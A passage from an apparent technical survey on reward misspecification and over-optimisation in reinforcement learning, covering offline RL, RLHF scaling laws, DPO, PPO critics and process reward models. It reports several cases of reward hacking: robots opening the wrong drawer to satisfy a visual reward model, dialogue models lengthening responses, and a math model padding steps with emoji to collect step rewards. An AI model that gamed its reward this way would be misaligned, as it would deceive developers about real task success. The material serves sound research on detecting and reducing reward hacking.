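Expert data has this property, since the only way to stay within it is to act like the expert. Mediocre data can also have it if bad attempts end early. In the Hopper medium data, an attempt's score is almost proportional to its length, because the robot earns reward until it falls. If the falls are deleted from the data, falling also becomes unfamiliar, and the critic's pessimism discourages it.

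A dataset is also positively biased if the proxy is nearly correct on the data. If the proxy differs from the true reward there by at most $\varepsilon$, after allowing for harmless potential-based terms, Li and colleagues' result limits a sufficiently pessimistic learner's loss to about $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This is the earlier bound for exact backups, except that errors outside the data no longer affect its main term.

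The bias in the Meta-World datasets came from how the researchers recorded them. Successful attempts ended in a permanent goal state, while failures timed out after 500 steps. The original environment does not end an attempt when it succeeds, so all attempts have the same length and this bias is generally absent. On a peg-insertion task with the biased data, ATAC succeeded in 82 per cent of trials with the true reward and in 83 to 92 per cent with the wrong ones, compared with 58 per cent for imitation.

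Broad data removes much of the protection against wrong rewards. The Hopper medium-replay dataset contains behaviour from many policies, including several ways to stay upright. With zero or negated rewards, PSPI learned to keep the robot upright for the full 1,000 steps but not to move it forward quickly. It scored 32 with zero rewards and 31 with negated rewards, compared with 101 with the true reward.

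HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. On the medium-expert data, ATAC, PSPI, CQL and IQL all scored between 37 and 43 with the negated reward. The separate medium dataset averages 40.7, so these policies performed about as well as the weaker behaviour in the mixture. Varied data raises the best performance achievable with a correct reward, but it also contains more behaviours that a policy could learn from a wrong one.

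A dataset can also be biased towards bad behaviour, and then even the correct reward may not help. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset may persist after relabelling with a different reward. Their results also mean that a high score on these benchmarks does not show that an algorithm learned from the reward. They recommend also training on wrong rewards to measure how much the data contributes.

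### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

BEAR, described earlier, keeps the policy's actions close to the data. Another approach changes the critic's training objective instead. CQL, the best-known method of this kind, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\,Q(s,a)\Big)$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $y(s,a)$ is the usual backup target. The second part lowers the values of actions that the current policy $\pi$ chooses and raises the values of actions in the data. The number $\alpha$ sets its strength.

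Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability of an action in the data. For an action with $\beta > 0$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The size of the correction therefore depends on how often the policy chooses the action and how often the action appears in the data. Suppose that in some state a good action makes up 10 per cent of the data and a bad one 90 per cent, while the policy chooses them in the reverse proportions. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CQL lowers the good action's value by 0.4 and raises the bad one's by about 0.04. The bad action would then rank above the good one if the gap between their values had been less than 0.44 before the correction.

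Mao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify this weakness and propose a penalty that applies only to actions outside the data. Supported value regularisation (SVR) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\sum_{a:\,\beta(a\mid s)=0} u(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-Q_{\min}\big)^2$$

where $u$ is a distribution that covers every action and $Q_{\min} = R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ is the lowest value that any policy could have. Nobody can list all the missing actions in a continuous space. SVR therefore estimates the penalty over all actions by sampling from $u$, then subtracts the part that belongs to actions in the data, weighting each sample by $u/\beta$. It needs a model of $\beta$ for this, but only has to evaluate that model on actions that occur in the data.

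Mao and colleagues prove that, with values stored in a table, SVR converges to the best policy that uses only actions in the data. They also tested it in a small maze, using a random dataset with every rightward move removed from one region. Ordinary policy iteration overestimated the values and did poorly. CQL avoided the overestimation but still failed, while SVR found the best route that the data allowed.

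In one comparison on the Hopper medium data, SVR scored 103.5 and CQL scored 53.0. Li and colleagues obtained 85.0 with a tuned CQL on Hopper medium data, so the size of SVR's advantage is uncertain.

Mao and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own rewards, but the effect of a wrong reward can be derived from SVR's objective. For actions in the data, SVR leaves the backup unchanged, so reward errors enter the values in full, as they do with twin critics. In the earlier table of three actions, SVR would still choose the overrated action B if the data contained all three.

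CQL changes the values of familiar actions, but its correction contains no term for the reward error. If the policy chose the wrongly scored action B more often than it appears in the data, CQL would lower B's value, but it would also lower the value of a correctly scored action with the same probabilities.

Penalties of this kind also do not always produce the survival instinct. If $R_{\min}$ is unknown, SVR uses the smallest reward in the dataset. With all rewards set to zero, $Q_{\min}$ is also zero, which equals the value of staying in the data forever. The critic then does not value familiar states more highly than unfamiliar ones, unlike ATAC's critic, which has a floor of −200.

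### Learning the reward from comparisons

The usual pipeline for offline preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons between short segments, labels every transition with the model's predictions, and runs an algorithm such as IQL on the labelled data. Kang and Oh (2026) point out in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* that the comparisons provide evidence about the difference between two segments' total rewards, but the usual TD loss treats the predicted reward for every step as correct.

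Their method, Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO), still fits a reward model first but changes how the critic learns from it. For a segment $\tau$, the critic implies a total reward of

$$\rho(\tau) = \sum_{t}\big[\,Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\,\big]$$

PVO trains $Q$ so that the difference in implied reward between two segments matches the difference in predicted reward:

$$\big(\rho(\tau^0) - \rho(\tau^1) - \hat r(\tau^0) + \hat r(\tau^1)\big)^2$$

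If the reward model scores one step 0.5 too high and another step in the same segment 0.5 too low, the TD loss trains the critic to reproduce both errors. The PVO loss for that segment depends only on its total reward, so the two errors cancel. Errors still enter training through any segment whose total is wrong, such as one that contains only one of the two steps.

Kang and Oh tested PVO on eight Meta-World tasks, using 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments that a computer labelled from the true reward. PVO had the highest average success rate among six methods, including IQL with a learned reward and two methods, DPPO and IPL, that train on preferences without a separate reward model. IQL matched PVO on one sweeping task but failed to learn one of the button-pressing tasks. PVO and IQL use the same networks and settings, so the change of loss accounts for the gap. Replacing the TD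 loss in two other algorithms, TD3+BC and XQL, also improved their results substantially.

Kang and Oh provide the most direct comparison in continuous control between an ordinary backup and an alternative when the reward is learned. They hypothesise that TD learning amplifies reward-model errors through the backup, while their loss spreads the errors over a whole segment. The gain could also come from the new loss being easier to optimise for unrelated reasons. Comparing the two losses when training on the true reward would help to separate these explanations, because reward errors could not cause any gain there.

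On one task, PVO performed only slightly worse when it had about 100 comparisons to learn from. This could mean that PVO tolerates a poor reward model, or that much of the information comes from the offline data. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown, while studying preference-based reward learning, had also seen offline algorithms do well on D4RL with zero or random rewards. Training PVO on a zero reward would show how much the comparisons contribute.

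PVO's theoretical guarantee also requires data that adequately cover every policy the critic might produce. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a permitted loss of $\varepsilon$. APPO, an earlier method by the same authors, needs more data as $\varepsilon$ shrinks but requires coverage of only one good policy.

### Optimising robot policies against visual reward models

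When a system collects new experience during training, a fixed dataset cannot limit its behaviour. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with reward models that score videos of a robot. The "critic" in the title is the reward model, not a value function. The main example is Robometer, which estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has carried out an instruction.

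In one task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues used the drawer positions recorded by the simulator to classify each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure (the robot opens the upper drawer instead) or another failure. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

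| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second visual reward model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer training produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on true completion (95 per cent interval about 5 to 13). The two sets of policies had moved about equally far from the starting policy, so the amount of change does not explain the difference. The effect carried over to a physical robot without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 per cent to 24.2 per cent after Robometer training and to 10.0 per cent after training on true completion.

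In this main protocol, Luo and colleagues used PPO with a learned value function (the critic), $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, and gave the reward only after the last of 75 decisions. At these settings, the final reward enters the first decision's advantage estimate directly with a weight of about 2 per cent, so the critic's predictions supplied most of the signal for early decisions. But wrong-object failures hardly increased when the policy was trained on true completion, with the same kind of critic and the reward again given only at the final step, so the difference must come from the reward.

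Luo and colleagues removed the critic in a second protocol. They froze the policy, which generates its movements from random noise, and trained only a selector that picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the whole attempt. They computed advantages by comparing the final scores of different attempts. The selector makes only one decision per attempt, so there is no Bellman backup.

Without a critic, wrong-object failures still rose in all five drawer runs that used Robometer. In one of them, they rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The selector trained on true completion in the same study reached 54 successes. Across two tasks and two reward models, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs without a critic. Severe over-optimisation therefore does not require a Bellman backup. The protocols with and without a critic also differ in how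 much of the policy they can change, so comparing them does not show whether the critic makes the problem better or worse.

Luo and colleagues explain the increase by selection. If training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy gives each attempt $\tau$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, but the overall average was 0.32 because most attempts achieved little. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both became more common, while attempts that achieved little became less common.

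Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a random wrong-object failure only 54 per cent of the time. Standard accuracy figures hid this weakness because most failures were easier to tell from successes.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy beside it. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so correct and wrong stacks competed directly. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would increase wrong stacks. In that arrangement, Robometer training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent, while in the other two wrong stacks disappeared.

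Luo and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the value estimate. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction does not mention to its original place, renders the video again and has Robometer score the new version. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit. Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. When they rendered the video again without moving the objects back, wrong-object failures rose as before. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, also failed in the drawer task because most successful attempts nudged another drawer slightly. Under this rule, the number of successful attempts fell from 88 to 25 of 512.

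## Language-model experiments with one reward at the end of a response

The drawer-opening robot received a single score at the end of each attempt. Language models usually learn the same way, from a reward model that scores the finished response once. Researchers often use a large reward model in place of human judges to track the true reward in this setting.

### The gold-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model, whose score counts as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains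 that a gold model is usually much larger than its proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by the KL divergence, in units called nats. For best-of-n it has an exact formula:

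$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing from 1,000 responses gives about 6 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's gold score to zero, wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

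The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak:

| Method | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $d = \alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $d = \alpha/\beta$ |
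| PPO | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 responses and 0.66 with 60,000. For PPO, suppose that $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The gold score then peaks at 0.74 at about 55 nats, falls to 0.50 by 200 nats, and returns to its starting value at about 400 nats.

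Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably does not hold near the start of training.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline. For PPO, one value of $\alpha$ worked for every reward-model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. The peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest change in $\beta$ has a large effect on it. In the PPO example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from 55 to about 245 nats and raises its height from 0.74 to 1.25.

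More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the reward models, but training for four passes over the same data instead of one did not.

Gao and colleagues expected reward models with equal loss on test data to withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for this. The earlier results from Wen and colleagues are evidence against it, since reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. In those experiments, accuracy predicted the outcome of PPO better when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, and the outcome of best-of-n better when it compared middling responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so mistakes among the best responses matter more.

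Policy size had less effect than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy either, though it did raise the proxy score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, much like stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments.

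### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using an existing classification of why this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of selecting on noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. A response with proxy score $p$ then has an expected true score of

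$$p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the true score, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.75 points of true score. Selection therefore makes the proxy overestimate the true score, but the true score keeps rising, so this kind of noise cannot explain a decline.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as the padded answers described earlier. Gao and colleagues think this is mostly responsible for both the decline and the $\beta$ term, while regressional effects lower $\alpha$.

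*Causal* Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart would require a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that the fitted curves may not hold for more capable ones.

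The decline appears in averages over many prompts but can be hard to see in a single one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

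### Over-optimisation without a backup

Best-of-n sampling has no critic and does not train the policy. It compares finished responses, so no value passes from one token to an earlier one. Its decline must come from errors in the reward model and from selecting the response with the highest score.

PPO uses a critic, but comparing it with best-of-n gives no clear evidence that the critic worsened over-optimisation. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to over-optimise. That difference reveals little about the critic, because a policy can change a lot in ways that do not affect the reward. The two methods had much more similar gold scores when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

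Direct alignment methods provide a separate test. They train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or a critic. The best-known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the formula from the robot experiments: under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this into the usual loss for comparisons:

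$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The policy thus serves as its own implicit reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and its largest model showed little or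 none.

Gao and colleagues' PPO curve also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the fit does not show that direct alignment follows PPO's curve in particular.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one comparison favouring the first over the second and one favouring the second over the first. If the starting policy gives these two responses equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy could give each a probability of one half, or it could give both almost none and put nearly all its probability on the third response, which appears in no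 comparison. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Over-optimisation can therefore occur in language models without a Bellman backup, as it did in the robot experiments without a critic. A critic could still make the problem worse or better.

### What a critic can add when the reward comes last

In the usual set-up, the reward at token $t$ is

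$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and the reward model's score is added at the last token, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out. The KL terms add up to $-\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ for the whole response. They come from known probabilities, so they contain no reward-model error. The only learned reward arrives at the end.

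This greatly limits what an exact backup can do. With $\gamma = 1$, the error in the value of a partial response is the average reward error over its possible endings:

$$\Delta(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,e(x,y) \mid s_t\,\big]$$

If the reward model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every finished response, the error in the estimated value of any partial response is also at most $\varepsilon$, whatever its length. The multiplier of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the earlier bounds does not apply because each response has only one learned reward. Suppose a reward model overrates a padded ending by 2 points, and one in five continuations of a half-written answer ends that way. The half-written answer is then overvalued by 0.4. As training changes the policy and makes the padded ending more common, this error can grow to at most 2, but the backup itself adds no error.

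Setting $\gamma$ below 1 would shrink the error at early tokens, but it would shrink the genuine reward by the same factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a score 500 tokens later is discounted to less than 1 per cent of its size. Discounting would also make a longer response worth less than a shorter one with the same positive score.

A learned critic can add its own errors when $\lambda$ is below 1. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a damaging case in mathematical reasoning. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only finished responses. It gives low scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's values rise as the text grows, and each token seems to improve the response. If the value rises by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, a token far from the end receives a false advantage of about 0.2, but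 one with only ten rises left receives about 0.08. Training then favours early tokens, and responses become shorter.

The reward in this experiment came from a rule-based check of the final answer, which was unlikely to favour any particular length, so the collapse in length came from value-estimation error. Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, then used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0.

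Using $\lambda = 1$ removes this bias from the policy's updates but leaves the critic with a difficult task. Every token in a response then has the same target, the final reward $R$. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show that the critic's loss on one response divides into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

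where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is their average. If the final reward is 1 and the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is $0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31$. The second part penalises any variation within the response, even when the chance of success really does change. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the critic would still learn the right values, since different endings of the same text would pull it in different directions. In practice, neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, which makes their values more alike.

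Li and colleagues compared a PPO critic's predictions with the success rates of many new continuations from the same points in a response. The success rates often jumped between reasoning steps, while the critic's predictions stayed almost flat. Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per response reduced its error by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at points 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through. The rewards in this experiment also came from checking answers. With a learned reward model, a flat critic at $\lambda = 1$ would give every token nearly the same advantage, so a falsely high final score would reinforce the whole response.

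### Training without a critic

If all tokens share one outcome, developers can drop the critic and compare whole responses. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to a prompt and uses the average score of the other responses as the baseline for each:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j$$

Lambert explains that the baseline does not bias the update because it leaves out the response's own score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a similar method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the average score of the whole group. *DeepSeekMath* argues that rewarding only the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

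These methods remove value-estimation error but not reward error. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, but the last should have scored 2, RLOO gives the last response an advantage of 4 instead of 0. The false score also lowers the advantage of each of the other three by 1.33. An error cancels only if it is the same for all responses to the prompt.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do not need the noise reduction a critic provides, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens. They ran PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. PPO reached lower rewards at lower $\lambda$, where it relies more on the critic's estimates at later tokens. They measured the proxy reward, so the result shows that bootstrapping hindered optimisation but does not show that it worsened over-optimisation. In a separate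 comparison, they tested vanilla policy gradient, which credits each token with the full return that follows it and uses a learned value only as a baseline. It beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate across their datasets and models.

### Comparisons with and without a critic

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison under a shared learned reward model in *VRPO*. They trained a dialogue assistant with PPO and with GRPO, starting from the same model, and had GPT-4o converse with the trained assistants. Both methods collapsed as the assistants exploited the reward model by writing longer responses. The final average score was 40.1 per cent for PPO and 36.2 per cent for GRPO. PPO with a redesigned critic ended at 83.8 per cent, and its response length stayed stable.

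The redesigned critic limits how much information about the text reaches the value prediction, and extra training losses direct it towards tokens where a language model's predictions are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a strong critic can filter out errors in the reward. But at $\lambda = 1$ a better baseline would not change the average direction of the updates, so any such filtering must work through bootstrapping or by reducing noise.

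They also trained on mathematics and science questions, labelling each with the original model's majority answer, which was often wrong. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests.

| Method | Critic | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| PPO | Yes | 20.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO | No | 14.4 | 35.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | No | 23.7 | 36.6 |
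| PPO with the redesigned critic | Yes | 25.1 | 38.1 |

PPO did much better than GRPO with the weaker model and slightly worse with the stronger one. Dr. GRPO beat ordinary PPO with both models. Details other than the critic therefore made a large difference, so the gap between PPO and GRPO does not measure the critic's effect.

*VIMPO* (2026) compares GRPO with its own method, VIMPO, which derives a value function from the policy. With a quarter of the rewards flipped at random, both methods got worse, but VIMPO still outperformed GRPO on every benchmark. VIMPO's policy update does not depend directly on each reward, which may make it less sensitive to wrong labels. Because the flips were random, the test does not cover a reward model that always overrates long answers.

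Training can also exploit a critic. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic from a PPO run on mathematics and used its value as the only reward for a new policy. The new policy first surpassed ordinary PPO and then lost the gain, which is the usual pattern when a policy over-optimises a proxy reward, in this case the critic.

None of these studies isolates the critic's effect on over-optimisation of a learned reward model, and no known published experiment does. Such an experiment would vary only $\lambda$ or the source of the baseline, keeping the gold model, proxy, starting policy and other PPO settings fixed. It would compare gold scores at equal proxy scores, since KL divergence alone can mislead.

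### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses it was trained on. Developers can repeat the whole cycle by collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Gao and colleagues work out what their PPO curve implies if a total distance $d$ is divided equally among $k$ such rounds:

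$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The formula assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. With $k$ rounds, the peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. In the earlier PPO example, four rounds would raise the best gold score from 0.74 to almost 3. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

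In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, the gold scores of first-round policies became negative, while those of fourth-round policies that restarted from the original model stayed positive.

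Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though part of that advantage may come from having more data. Training on only the latest comparisons, which kept the amount of data constant, also gave a large improvement over the first round, so fresh responses helped even without more data. At the smaller proxy size, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not clearly beat using the newest one.

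Restarting each round of policy training from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds, even though the reward model had new data.

Repeated labelling is expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a cheaper method, R2M, that updates the reward model during training without new human labels. It works as follows:

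1. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the system keeps the internal activations of its last layer.
2. A small attention module passes information from these activations to the reward model, which scores the responses.
3. After the policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scored response to each prompt as a new preference pair.
4. It retrains only the attention module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra loss that spreads out the scores within each group.

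R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent with RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a smaller model, it raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 or 78.6 per cent, depending on the policy. Replacing the activations with random noise reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4 per cent, so the activations carried useful information.

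However, R2M builds its preference pairs from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model strongly overrates a response, R2M labels that response as the better one and trains on the mistake. Huang and colleagues do not report gold scores during training, so their results show that the final policies were better, but not whether the decline in gold score began later or disappeared.

### What a gold model cannot measure

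Using a gold model means defining the true reward as the output of another network, which makes it easy to measure but leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model with the same weakness as the human judges would score that as a success.

The gold model and its proxies may also have similar errors, since all of them were versions of GPT-3 in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If they all score confident wrong answers too highly, the gold and proxy scores rise together and the experiment shows no over-optimisation. The labels always marked the response with the higher gold score as better, so they were also more consistent than labels from people, who disagree and change their minds.

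The curves were fitted to data from one main set of prompts, two policy sizes and mostly default PPO settings. Average scores can also hide differences between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, even later rounds where the averages had come close together.

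## Language-model experiments with a reward at every step

When a reward model scores only the finished response, the error in the value of a partial response cannot exceed the largest error in that one score. Scoring every step removes this limit, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps, and a solution with 50 steps has 50 learned rewards.

### What a process reward model scores

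A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step. Most experiments use mathematics, where a step is usually a line or a short paragraph. People can provide the training labels, as in PRM800K, a dataset in which annotators judged whether each step was correct. A cheaper method is to have a language model complete the solution several times from a given step, and to count the step as correct if any completion reaches the right answer.

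Human labellers judge the step itself, whereas a label based on completions measures whether the solution can still succeed, which makes it closer to a value than to a reward. Adding up completion-based scores rewards the model again at every step for being in a promising position, which is the mistake that Marklund and colleagues analysed in their three-state world.

Developers also use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, commonly ranking each solution by its lowest step score. Adding the scores instead can produce a very different ranking.

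| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, the last one wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.5 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| The same with another easy step before the error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.5 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| Correct in two steps | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| One safe opening step and no answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the rewards ranks the failed four-step solution above the correct two-step one, and each extra easy step raises the failed solution's total further. At $\gamma = 1$, the returns from its four steps are 2.2, 1.3, 0.4 and −0.5, so the first three steps look worth repeating. Discounting limits the total, but an endless series of steps scoring 0.9 still has a return of 90 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

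This can happen even if every 0.9 the PRM gives an easy step correctly indicates that the step is valid. The reward error comes from rewarding validity when the true reward is for solving the problem, and it has the same sign at nearly every step.

The minimum has the opposite weakness. Adding a step can never raise it, so the unfinished solution ties with the correct one.

### Clipping the scores or taking differences

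In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed the first of these problems when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO on mathematics questions. They are a different group from the one that ran the gold-model experiment. The success reward for a correct final answer had a weight of 5, and the PRM's score for each step had a weight of 1, so six extra steps scoring 0.9 each added more reward than a correct answer.

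In one case the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It began with short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then produced steps containing a single word or an emoji. These later steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the return, which reached 146.

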